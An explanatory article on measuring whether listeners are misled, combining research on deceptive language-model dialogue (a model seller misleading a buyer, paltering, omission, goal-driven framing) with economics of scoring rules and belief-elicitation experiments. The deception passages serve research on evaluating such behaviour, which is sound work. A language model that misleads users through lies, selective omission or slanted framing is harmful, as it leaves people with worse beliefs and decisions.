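# Measuring whether a listener was misled: eliciting beliefs from people and from simulated listeners

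## What it means to be misled, and what has to be measured

A speaker misleads a listener when something the speaker says or leaves out makes the listener's beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long studied how people do this when they sell, bargain or testify. Now that language models do some of the selling and advising, computer scientists want to measure it too. They can judge whether each of the speaker's messages is false or deceptive (an utterance-based metric), or compare what the listener ends up believing with what is true (an outcome-based metric). The outcome-based metric seems closer to what people mind about being misled, but it depends on knowing what somebody believes, which nobody can observe directly.

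In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a seller trying to bring a buyer to a house showing. A handful of yes-or-no features describe the house, and on each of them the seller can tell the truth, say something false or keep quiet. Suppose the buyer cares about whether there is a garage, whether the basement stays dry all year, and whether the roof is sound. The house has a garage, but the basement floods most springs and the roof leaks.

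A buyer visits a house in August and asks about the basement. The seller truthfully says, "Go down and look, it's bone dry." The buyer may come to believe, with 90% confidence, that the basement stays dry all year. If a researcher asks how confident they are, the buyer may say "about 75%" because they are cautious, like round figures, or don't want to look gullible. A buyer who plans to keep books in the basement might then make an offer because they believe it stays dry, while one who plans to fill it with concrete would make the same offer whatever they believed. The researcher can record the seller's words, the buyer's answer and the offer, but has to infer the belief.

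### Why judging the statements is not enough

The August remark would pass any fact-check. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this active use of true statements to create a false impression "paltering", and distinguishes it from lying and from omission. In the paper's example, a used car has failed to start twice in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. The seller would be lying to say "This car has never had problems", and paltering to reply that it drives very smoothly and started first time last week in the freezing cold. If the buyer instead assumes aloud that the car has had no trouble, and the seller doesn't correct them, the seller misleads by omission. After a palter, the speaker tends to point out that every word was true, while the listener tends to complain of having been misled. A metric that counts false statements would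 miss the palter because it contains none.

True statements can mislead even when they are irrelevant. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) gave people a story about a series of thefts with two suspects and asked, after each clue, how probable it was that a given suspect was guilty. Some clues were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so they should not have changed anyone's answer. They shifted answers by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.051 when an explicit "no new information" message replaced those clues. Participants often went straight back to 0.5, as if they had discarded the earlier evidence, though it is harder to tell whether their beliefs changed or only the numbers they gave. A seller might therefore be able to reduce a buyer's suspicions about the basement by saying true but irrelevant things about the house.

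Omission is even harder for an utterance-based metric to handle. If the seller never mentions the roof and the buyer never asks, there is no utterance to judge. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models and found that all of them test for fabrication, 18% test for omission, and only three address true but misleading statements. They attribute the gap to the need for someone to specify what the speaker should have said when scoring an omission, and to judge what the audience would infer when scoring a misleading truth. Both judgments require considering the listener as well as the utterance.

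Analysing the text alone can reveal things that a fact-check cannot. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 language model configurations the same six facts, three favourable and three adverse, and had each write a neutral summary and then one for an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The models hardly ever left out the adverse facts, but they moved the favourable ones forward and softened the adverse ones. On a framing scale from −1 to 1, every model shifted towards the institution's goal by between 0.15 and 0.30. But Giannouris and colleagues did not ask any readers what they believed afterwards, and a reader who sees all six facts may form much the same view whatever their order. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, comes closer to measuring readers' beliefs by comparing the interpretation a reader would probably form with the one the evidence warrants, but the reader's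 interpretation is still estimated from the text.

An utterance-based metric also errs in the other direction, by counting false statements that mislead nobody. If the seller says "that basement has never flooded" but the buyer has already noticed the tide mark on the wall, the seller has lied without misleading the buyer. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) discusses a class of such statements called puffery, inflated claims that buyers fully expect and discount.

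### Misled, deceived, lied to

In ordinary English, "deceive" is a success verb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains. Someone deceives a buyer only if the buyer ends up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie if the buyer sees through it. Many philosophers also hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not.

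A belief score can't show whether the speaker meant to mislead. A seller who inherited a house in June and has no idea that it floods might tell a buyer "it's bone dry", and so might a seller who has bailed out the basement every April for ten years. Only the second is deceiving the buyer, but the buyer's beliefs are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is the same too. Evidence about intent has to come from facts about the speaker, such as what the seller knew and stood to gain.

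Research on language models has split along this line, often under the single word "deception". *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from a psychological definition of deception as a deliberate attempt, "whether successful or not". It computes two scores from the model's answers, one for leaning consistently towards some hidden goal and one for contradicting, on a hard question, what the model got right on an easier, related one. The design includes no listener. Shi and colleagues instead define deception as producing outputs that systematically create or maintain false beliefs in recipients, whatever process produced them. A lie that convinces nobody can therefore count as deception under only the first definition, while a sincere mistake that convinces everybody can count under only the second. American consumer law leans towards the listener. In Sobel's summary,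 the Federal Trade Commission sets three conditions, none of which concerns the seller's intent: the practice must mislead, it must do so from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably, and it must have a material effect.

### A score for being misled

To measure any of this, "believes" has to become a quantity. The usual choice is a probability: the buyer's belief in a statement is a number *b* between 0 and 1, and the truth *t* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The distance from the truth is then |*t* − *b*|, and the general before-and-after score is

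score = |*t* − *b*(after the message)| − |*t* − *b*(baseline)|.

A positive score means the listener has been misled, and a negative score means the listener has learned something. With several facts, the score uses the sum of the distances. Abdulhai and colleagues call their version of this formula "belief misalignment".

Whether a listener counts as misled depends heavily on the baseline against which their belief is compared. In an invented example, the statement "the basement stays dry" is false, so *t* = 0. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.7, since most basements on the street are dry. Asked directly, the seller says, "We did get some water down there once, in the big storm." This is true but incomplete, and the buyer's belief falls to 0.5. Compared with the buyer's initial belief, the answer moved the buyer closer to the truth, but a different baseline could show that it misled them.

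| Baseline | Belief that the basement stays dry | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.70 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | Better informed |
| After silence (the seller ducks the question) | 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10 | Misled |
| After a fully informative seller | 0.05 | 0.50 − 0.05 = +0.45 | Badly misled |

The middle row depends on how people interpret silence. A buyer who asks a direct question and gets no answer will probably suspect something, which is why the belief drops to 0.4. If the buyer never asked, they have no reason to infer anything from the silence, so that baseline is the belief they arrived with.

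The first row is the most practical baseline because researchers can ask the same buyer twice. The other two describe conversations that did not take place, so researchers need other buyers who were told nothing or the full story, or a model of what those buyers would have thought. But the first baseline may not register what a seller leaves out. Suppose the buyer arrives believing at 0.8 that the roof is sound, hears nothing about it, and leaves believing the same. Measured from the earlier belief, the score is zero. Measured against a seller who would have lowered the belief to 0.05, it is 0.75. Philosophers disagree about this kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that some count preventing a person from acquiring a true belief as "negative deception", while others say it only keeps the person in the dark. A researcher who chooses a baseline therefore takes a side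 in that disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

Adding up distances over several facts can hide a lie. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on the garage and 0.7 on the dry basement, a total distance from the truth of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. The seller truthfully says there is a garage, lies that the basement never floods, and the buyer fully believes both. The total distance is now 0 + 1 = 1, so the score is −0.2 and the buyer does not count as misled, because the improvement on the garage outweighs the harm from the lie. With squared distances, the same conversation scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.49) = +0.26, and the buyer does count as misled. I would not trust a single total without the figures for each fact beside it.

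### Sobel's definition

Sobel gives the idea of being "further from the truth" an exact meaning. In his model a sender knows the state of the world and sends a message, and the receiver then spreads probability over the possible states. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, which one can check without knowing anything about the receiver. Deception needs the receiver's beliefs. Write μ(·|*m*) for the beliefs that follow message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent some other message *n*, one that leaves the true state with a probability above zero, such that

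μ(·|*m*) = *p* μ(·|*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no probability at all. Put loosely, the beliefs after *m* are the beliefs after *n* watered down with pure error. In the house, the full story would have put 0.95 on flooding, and the story about the big storm put 0.5 on it. The equation holds with *p* = 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so the half-told story is deceptive.

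Sobel's baseline is the best belief the speaker could have produced, and he argues against using the belief the listener held beforehand. Suppose a buyer warms to the house during any friendly visit, so that their belief that the basement is dry rises from 0.7 to 0.8 whatever the seller says. Measured from the earlier belief, the seller cannot avoid misleading this buyer. Under Sobel's definition the seller does not deceive the buyer, because no other message would have produced a better belief. For the same reason, a listener who ignores the speaker cannot be deceived. The definition also covers the garage trick. The buyer who believed both claims gives no probability to the house as it really is, with a garage and a wet basement, so the message is deceptive if some other message would have left the truth possible.

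The standard is strict. Wherever full disclosure is possible, partial disclosure counts as deception, and Sobel suspects that his definition permits "too much" deception. The standard also depends on what the sender expects the receiver to believe, which may differ from what a researcher later finds. Sobel separates deception from harm, which he calls damage. A message is damaging if another would have led the receiver to a better decision. The buyer with the concrete mixer can be deceived about the basement and lose nothing. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), the abstract of a later talk by Sobel, describes a family of definitions, each paired with a class of preferences for which behaviour is deceptive exactly when it harms the listener. A buyer's actions are therefore evidence of the buyer's beliefs only to someone who also knows what the buyer wants.

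### From belief to score

The worked example gives the buyer's belief as 0.5, but a researcher has to infer a belief from what the buyer reports. This means assuming that the report matches the belief, or differs from it in a known way. The researcher then uses a baseline and a measure of distance to turn the report into a score, assuming that asking the question did not change the answer. Many studies of language models have no human buyer. Instead, a second language model reads the conversation and supplies the beliefs, so the score applies to people only if the simulated listener's stated beliefs change where people's would.

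This last step can fail without anyone noticing. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a language model played a non-expert user who read an answer and then stated a plan, and a second model judged whether the plan was harmful or uninformed. Some of the answers lacked information that mattered to the decision. Yet the share of harmful plans was 20% in the comparison condition and between 20% and 23% in all the others, even where the answer had shrunk to a few words. The paper's explanation is that the reader was a capable model and filled the gaps from its own knowledge. A simulated buyer of that kind might well ask about the roof unprompted. The experiment does not show whether human readers would cope as well.

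## Theory: payment rules meant to make honest reports pay

The buyer who is 90% sure that the basement stays dry, but tells a researcher "about 75%", loses nothing by misreporting. Economists try to change that by tying payment to the answer. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by offering people bets at varying odds. Researchers today usually use a scoring rule. Before asking, they announce what each possible report will earn if the statement turns out to be true and what it will earn if false. Economists call the rule "proper" if no report earns more on average than the honest one, and "strictly proper" if every other report earns less.

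The most obvious rule, a linear one, isn't proper. Suppose the buyer reports a probability *r* that the basement will stay dry, and the researcher pays *r* dollars if it does and 1 − *r* dollars if it floods. A buyer whose belief is 0.9 expects 82 cents from reporting 0.9 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), but 90 cents from reporting 1. Healy points out in *ExpEcon Methods* that under this rule everyone whose belief is above one half should report 1, and everyone whose belief is below it should report 0.

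### The quadratic rule

Write *p* for the buyer's belief that the statement is true (the *b* of the deception score). Under the quadratic scoring rule, the researcher pays

1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true, and 1 − *r*² if it is false.

A buyer who cares only about the average payment, whom economists call risk neutral, therefore expects

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *r*²].

The derivative with respect to *r* is 2*p*(1 − *r*) − 2(1 − *p*)*r*, which simplifies to 2(*p* − *r*). It is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when the report is above it, so the buyer does best at *r* = *p*. Multiplying out the squares gives the price of any other report:

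expected payment = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on the report. Reporting 0.75 while believing 0.9 lowers the expected payment by 0.15² = 0.0225, or a little over two cents if the maximum payment is a dollar.

Squaring the error encourages honest reports because each equal increase in a report adds less to the payment if the statement is true and subtracts more if it is false. Each increase is in effect a bet. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 9 cents if the statement is true and subtracts 11 cents if it is false, so it raises the expected payment for anyone whose belief is above 0.55. Moving from 0.9 to 1 adds 1 cent if the statement is true and subtracts 19 cents if it is false, so it raises the expected payment only for someone whose belief is above 0.95.

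The quadratic rule descends from a score that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described the whole family of proper rules. If a rule is strictly proper, a graph of what an honest person expects to earn against what they believe is bowl-shaped, and the two payments attached to each report define a straight line that touches the curve at that belief. Any bowl-shaped curve will produce such a rule. The best-known alternative to the quadratic is the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what happened. Under this rule, a person who reports 0 for something that then happens owes an infinite sum, so researchers have to cap the loss. Schlag and colleagues note that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

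### What risk aversion does

Most people in laboratory experiments behave as if they would accept a lower average payment for more certainty, even when the stakes are small, as they usually are. Under the quadratic rule, they can get that certainty at little cost by reporting 0.5, which earns 75 cents whatever happens.

Suppose the buyer gets utility *u*(*x*) from a payment of *x*. They now choose *r* to maximise *p u*(1 − (1 − *r*)²) + (1 − *p*) *u*(1 − *r*²). Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition

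*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × [*u*′(1 − *r*²) / *u*′(1 − (1 − *r*)²)],

where *u*′ is the value of a little extra money at a given payment. For a risk-neutral buyer *u*′ is the same everywhere, the last factor equals 1, and *r* = *p*. For a risk-averse buyer, extra money is worth more when the payment is low. If *r* is above one half, the low payment is the one for a false statement, so the last factor exceeds 1 and the report has to fall below the belief to restore the balance. Below one half the same thing happens in reverse.

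Square-root utility makes a convenient example. A buyer with *u*(*x*) = √*x* would take a sure 25 cents as readily as a coin flip for a dollar. The condition becomes

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × √[(1 − (1 − *r*)²) / (1 − *r*²)],

and solving it numerically gives these reports:

| Belief | Best report with square-root utility |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 |
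| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 0.94 |

The best reports for beliefs below one half mirror these, so a belief of 0.20 becomes a report of 0.26. For the buyer with a belief of 0.80, the best report is 0.737 before rounding. It pays 93 cents if the basement stays dry, instead of the 96 cents for reporting 0.80, and 46 cents instead of 36 if it floods. The average payment falls by only 0.4 of a cent.

A deception score based on these reports therefore understates the effect. If a seller raises a buyer's belief that a basement is dry from 0.20 to 0.80, when in fact it floods, the belief has moved 0.60 further from the truth, but the reports have moved only about 0.47. Two equally misled groups of buyers would also get different scores if one group disliked risk more.

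A higher belief always produces a higher report, so for a single statement the report at least moves in the same direction as the belief. But over several statements, the total distance from the truth can fall in the buyer's beliefs and rise in the reports. Suppose the seller truthfully mentions the garage, raising that belief from 0.50 to 0.70, and falsely praises the basement, raising that one from 0.80 to 0.98. The distances from the truth change by −0.20 and +0.18, so overall the buyer ends up slightly better informed. The reports go from 0.50 to 0.65 and from 0.74 to 0.94. Their distances change by −0.15 and +0.20, so the buyer counts as misled.

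The square root is only an illustration. A buyer who thought of the payment as a tiny addition to their savings would be almost risk neutral over a dollar, which is presumably why Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small. But small stakes don't always help. With square-root utility over the payment itself, dividing every payment by ten doesn't change the best report, because √(*x*/10) is √*x* times a constant. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof by Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich that smaller stakes reduce the distortion only for people whose relative risk aversion rises with the amount of money involved, and increase it for people whose relative risk aversion falls.

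### Why a better money formula will not do

If the researcher knows how risk-averse the buyer is, the payments can compensate for it. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, a paper dated 23 November, work this out for exponential utility, *u*(*z*) = −e^(−θ*z*), where a larger θ means stronger risk aversion. They prove that a rule is proper for such a person exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θ*s*) are lines touching an arched curve from above, the mirror image of Savage's bowl. One way to build such a rule is to take any proper rule *S* with payments between 0 and 1 and pay

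*s* = −(1/θ) ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θ))*S*]

in its place. Take θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, and let *S* be the quadratic rule. The safe report of 0.5 now earns 68 cents instead of 75. An honest report of 0.80 earns 94 or 29 cents, where it used to earn 96 or 36. All the payments in between the extremes have shrunk, but the safe one has shrunk by enough that retreating towards it no longer pays.

A researcher rarely knows θ, and it differs from person to person. One option, proposed by Theo Offerman and colleagues, is to estimate it by asking each participant about events with known odds, such as dice rolls, and plotting the reports against the odds. The researcher can then use the curve to infer the participant's beliefs from later reports. This method takes many extra questions, and it fails wherever a participant gives the same report for a range of odds. If a participant reports 0.5 across such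 a range, a later report of 0.5 could stand for any of those odds.

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no single formula gives everybody, whatever their attitude to risk, an incentive to report honestly if it pays a fixed sum for each combination of report and outcome. Intuitively, the researcher observes only whether the basement flooded, which isn't enough to separate the buyer's belief from the buyer's attitude to risk.

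Liu and Saona show that only two kinds of fixed-payment rule are proper for every positive θ at once. One ignores the report, and the other pays a higher amount if the outcome the person called more likely happens and a lower amount otherwise. (There is some extra freedom for reports of exactly 0 or 1.) The proof starts from the most cautious possible person, who looks only at the worse of the two payments. Under the quadratic rule, the worse payment is 75 cents for a report of 0.5 and nothing for a report of 1, so this person reports 0.5 whatever they believe. To prevent that, every report between 0 and 1 must have the same worse payment. If two reports have that payment in the same state, they must also pay the same in the other state, or one would simply be better than the other. That leaves at most two patterns of payment, and the switch between them must come at a report of one half.

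So fixed payments that keep answers honest however risk-averse the buyer is can reveal only whether the buyer thinks the basement is more likely dry than not. If a seller raised the buyer's probability of a dry basement from 0.55 to 0.95, the buyer's answer would not change, but a smaller rise from 0.45 to 0.55 would look like a reversal of the buyer's view.

### Paying in chances

The solution is to offer a single fixed prize and let the report affect only the chance of winning it. Caution about money then gives people no reason to distort their reports. The statistician Cedric Smith suggested this method in 1961, and several people later applied it to beliefs. The best-known version is Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule (*The Binarized Scoring Rule*, 2013). In the basement example, it would work as follows.

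1. The buyer reports *r*, the probability that the basement stays dry.
2. The researcher finds out whether it does, and computes the squared error: (1 − *r*)² if it stays dry, *r*² if it floods.
3. The researcher draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The buyer wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the random number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

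A squared error of 0.19 beats the random number 81% of the time, so the chance of winning is always one minus the squared error. That makes it 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the statement is true and 1 − *r*² if it is false, which are the old quadratic payments turned into probabilities. Averaged over the buyer's own uncertainty, the chance of winning is

*W* = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

If the prize is worth *u*(*A*) to the buyer and losing is worth *u*(*B*), expected utility is *u*(*B*) + [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)] × *W*. The shape of *u* between those two points has no effect. Anyone who prefers the prize to losing wants *W* as large as possible, and *W* is largest at *r* = *p*. Schlag and van der Weele show that the same conversion works for any scoring rule with bounded payments, which excludes the logarithmic rule.

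The conversion also explains Liu and Saona's odd-looking formula. Their adjusted payment is the guaranteed sum that a person with risk aversion θ would accept in exchange for a ticket that wins a dollar with probability *S*. The researcher needs to know θ to calculate that sum, but not to use the binarized rule, which gives the person the ticket itself.

The rule instead assumes that people combine chances in a particular way. A buyer who believes 0.9 and reports 0.9 has a 99% chance of the prize if the basement stays dry and a 19% chance if it floods. To see that this report is better than any other, the buyer must combine their own uncertainty about the basement with the researcher's random draw into a single chance of winning: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 19% = 91%. Healy calls this "subjective-objective reduction" and shows that the rule needs this assumption, because a person who does not combine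 the two in this way will have a reason to misreport under some rescaled version of the rule.

The rule can still work under some departures from standard theory. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), the longer working-paper version, extends the proof to people who overweight or underweight probabilities, provided that they still prefer a higher chance of the prize. For prospect theory, the best-known account of such behaviour, the proof also requires that losing doesn't feel like a gain, so the result might not hold if losers get a consolation prize. The proof further assumes that the buyer has no other financial stake in the basement, an assumption that every scoring rule needs.

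### Matching probabilities

Another method asks the buyer to compare two ways of winning the same prize. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a list. (BDM stands for Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who devised a similar procedure for finding out what someone would pay for a good.) The list for the basement would have a hundred rows:

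| Row | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 if the basement stays dry | 1% chance of $20 |
| 2 | $20 if the basement stays dry | 2% chance of $20 |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $20 if the basement stays dry | 100% chance of $20 |

The buyer will want option A in the early rows and option B in the late ones, so they only have to say where they would switch. The researcher then picks one row at random and gives the buyer whichever option they chose there. A buyer who thinks the basement has a 90% chance of staying dry should switch at about row 90.

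Suppose this buyer says 75 instead of 90. If the researcher picks row 80, the buyer gets an 80% chance of $20 and gives up a bet that they thought had a 90% chance. If the buyer says 95 and the researcher picks row 93, they keep the bet and miss a 93% chance of $20. A false answer only matters on rows between it and 90, where it gives the buyer the option they think is less likely to win, so it can hurt them but never help.

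The economist Edi Karni formalized the method in 2009, though Schlag and colleagues find it in a 1973 paper by Wesley Ducharme and Michael Donnell, and Healy thinks it comes almost directly from Savage. In Karni's version, the researcher draws a number *q* at random between 0 and 1 instead of using a list. If *q* is below the report, the buyer gets the bet on the basement. Otherwise, the buyer gets a lottery that wins with probability *q*, which takes a second random draw to settle. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, explains why the second draw matters, using a related problem in which the researcher wants a quantile instead of a probability. If the researcher skipped that draw and paid the lottery's average value in cash, the person would be comparing a risky bet with sure money, and honest reporting would again be best only for risk-neutral people.

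The list relies on weaker assumptions about people than the binarized rule does. It requires only that the buyer avoid any set of answers that they like less on some row and no better on any other. The buyer doesn't have to blend the two kinds of chance or maximise expected utility. But a buyer might see the list as one big gamble instead of a hundred separate choices. Healy warns that if such people collapse the gamble into overall probabilities, and also depart from expected utility, the argument for honesty fails.

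Dislike of unknown odds causes a different problem. A buyer may think the basement of a house they have seen once is equally likely to flood or stay dry, but prefer a lottery with a known 45% chance to a bet that the basement stays dry. They would switch at row 45 or earlier. They would be answering honestly about which options they prefer, but the reported probability would be lower than their belief. If the same buyer filled in a second list for "the basement floods", they might switch early there too, and the two reports would add up to less than 1. Comparing the two lists is a useful check, though it requires asking more questions.

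### How little a wrong answer costs

These results show that reporting honestly is the best strategy, but not that it is much better than reporting something slightly different. Under the binarized rule, a report that differs from the person's belief by 0.10 lowers the chance of winning by 0.10², or one percentage point. With an $8 prize, that reduces the expected payment by 8 cents.

The list is flatter still. If the buyer reports *r*, then with probability *r* the researcher picks a row where the buyer chose the bet, which wins with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *r* the buyer gets a lottery, and the lotteries between *r* and 1 win with an average probability of (1 + *r*)/2. The overall chance is

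*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 + *r*)/2 = ½ + *p*²/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2.

The penalty is half as large, so an error of 0.10 costs half a percentage point. For a buyer with a belief of 0.80, the chances of winning look like this:

| Report | Binarized rule | List of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| 0.75 | 83.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.70 | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.50 | 75.0% | 77.5% |

Average income changes little near the honest report, so a buyer who likes round numbers, or would rather not look gullible, can adjust the report accordingly and lose almost no money. This flatness also helps to explain why risk aversion distorts reports so much under the quadratic money rule. A small move from the honest report towards 0.5 barely lowers average income but noticeably reduces the risk.

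The researcher also cannot strengthen the incentives at every belief by designing a different rule. The penalty for a small error near the honest report depends on how strongly Savage's curve bends at that belief, and the total bending is limited because chances have to stay between 0 and 1. The quadratic rule spreads the bending evenly, and Healy shows that any other rule paying in chances must have weaker incentives at some belief. A researcher who expected beliefs near 0.9 could concentrate the incentive there, for instance by making rows 80 to 100 of the list more likely to be picked, but would then have to explain this to the buyer and accept weaker incentives elsewhere. The researcher can also offer a bigger prize, which, under a rule that pays in chances, raises the penalty for an error without bringing risk aversion back in.

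In theory, the binarized rule gives people a stronger incentive, while the list relies on weaker assumptions. Recent advice leans towards the list. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, dismisses binarization as one of several "band-aid fixes" for the quadratic rule and argues for menus of choices. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, also recommends the list for the probability of an event, but he would explain it in the opening instructions and then let people type in a number without seeing the list. Only experiments can show whether people respond to either method as the theory predicts.

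A payment rule may also have to give people a reason to think. A buyer who has to read a long exchange with a seller before forming a view may not bother if reading carefully earns them nothing. Liu and Saona ask which rule, with payments between 0 and 1, makes a person willing to bear the highest cost of becoming informed. In their example, the person starts with a probability of 0.5, and research will move it to 0.75 or 0.25. The best rule pays 1 if the person picks the correct outcome and 0 otherwise. The research raises their chance of being paid from 0.5 to 0.75, so a risk-neutral person would spend up to 0.25 on it. Under the quadratic rule, the same research raises the expected payment from 0.75 to 0.8125, so it is worth only 0.0625 to them.

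The stronger incentive comes with a loss of detail, because a person who believes 0.75 earns the same by reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. Liu and Saona prove that, for two-outcome questions and any degree of risk aversion known to the researcher, some rule with a single break at the person's starting belief motivates them at least as well as any other rule. Such a rule reveals only whether the belief has gone up or down. In a study of deception, a researcher who knows the truth about the basement and the buyer's starting belief can still tell from the direction of the change whether the seller misled the buyer on that point, but not by how much.

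### What can be paid for

Every rule so far, whether it pays in money or in chances, requires the researcher to find out whether the event happened. Healy stresses that the researcher must be able to observe this, and prove it to the participants, before the experiment ends. In a study with an invented house this is easy, because the researcher decided in advance that the basement floods. With a real house, a surveyor could check whether the roof leaks today, but nobody can check whether the basement floods next spring until then. This is why large household surveys usually ask about expectations without paying for accuracy.

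Some statements can never be checked against a fact. A seller may persuade a buyer that the street is charming, that the price is fair, or that a garage matters more than a garden. If the buyer reports a probability of 0.8 for one of these statements, no later fact will show whether that report deserved a high or low payment. Sometimes the researcher can ask about a related fact instead, such as whether an independent valuer would put the house within 5% of the asking price, but then the buyer is reporting a belief about the valuer, not about whether the price is fair.

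A scoring rule can reward honesty about opinions even when there is no fact to check them against. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then giving higher scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose a hundred buyers say whether they found the seller trustworthy. Everyone predicts that 20% will say no, but 30% do. "No" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while "yes" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do, so they should expect the others to underestimate how common it is, and expect to score best by stating it. This argument holds only if the group is large and each person assumes that the others are answering honestly.

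With Prelec's method, a researcher could therefore get honest answers about whether buyers ended up trusting the seller. But the researcher could not compute a deception score from them, because the formula needs a value of *t* and an opinion has none.

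## Laboratory tests in which the correct probability is known

In a study of basements, a researcher who hears "75%" from a buyer can't check it against what the buyer really believes, so the study can't show whether a payment rule works. Economists therefore test these rules on questions where they have told participants the correct probability. For example, they tell a participant that the red urn has an 8 in 10 chance of being picked, then ask how likely it is that the red urn was picked. Anyone who understands the question and wants the prize should report 80%, so the researcher can treat any other report as an error and measure its size and direction.

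The method assumes that people believe the odds they hear. It also leaves out most of what a listener normally does, because nobody has to judge a seller. A rule that does well on such an easy question might still do badly on a harder one, but if a rule does badly here, the difficulty of the question is unlikely to be the reason.

### Showing people the payments

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a prize, on 299 students in Pittsburgh. Each of ten rounds began with a random choice between a red urn and a blue one. The students knew the chance that the urn was red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and reported it on a slider. They then saw two balls drawn from the chosen urn, one at a time, and gave a new report after each. The prize was $8, and the instructions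 in every version said that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning it.

The payment rule stayed the same throughout. Danz and colleagues varied only what the students learned about it:

- **Information:** the screen displayed the chance of winning under each urn as the student moved the slider, and again after the round.
- **Calculator:** students had all of that, plus a tool that combined the two chances into one.
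- **No Information:** students knew the size of the prize and that accuracy paid best, but saw no chances.
- **Description:** students also read a short account of how the prize draw worked, without worked figures.
- **Feedback:** students began as in No Information, but saw the chances they had earned at the end of each round.

The table gives the percentage of first reports that differed from the stated probability. For stated probabilities other than 50%, the last two columns split these errors by direction, leaving out the few reports that fell on the opposite side of 50% from the stated probability.

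| Treatment | All | Stated 50% | Stated 20, 30, 70 or 80% | Of these, towards 50% | Of these, towards nearer of 0 and 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| No Information | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
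| Feedback, rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

Students who saw exactly how the rule rewarded honesty (the Information group) were about twice as likely to misreport as students who had to take it on trust (the No Information group). Only 15% of the Information group reported the stated probability every time, compared with 50% of the No Information group. The average error was about 17 percentage points, which is too large to be a slip of the mouse. Both groups answered the same question, so misunderstanding it wouldn't explain the gap between them.

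The payments may explain why. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes those figures to 91% and 51%. This lowers the student's overall chance of winning, because red is four times as likely as blue, but it can look attractive because it gives up only 5 points to gain 15. One student stayed at 50% because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

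Danz and colleagues use the differences between treatments to divide up the errors on probabilities other than 50%. Roughly 38% would have happened anyway, since the No Information group made that many. About 25% disappeared when students had the calculator, so those probably came from trouble combining two chances. The other 37% came from something else about the payments, perhaps a wish to hedge between the urns. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the explanation, because students' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their errors.

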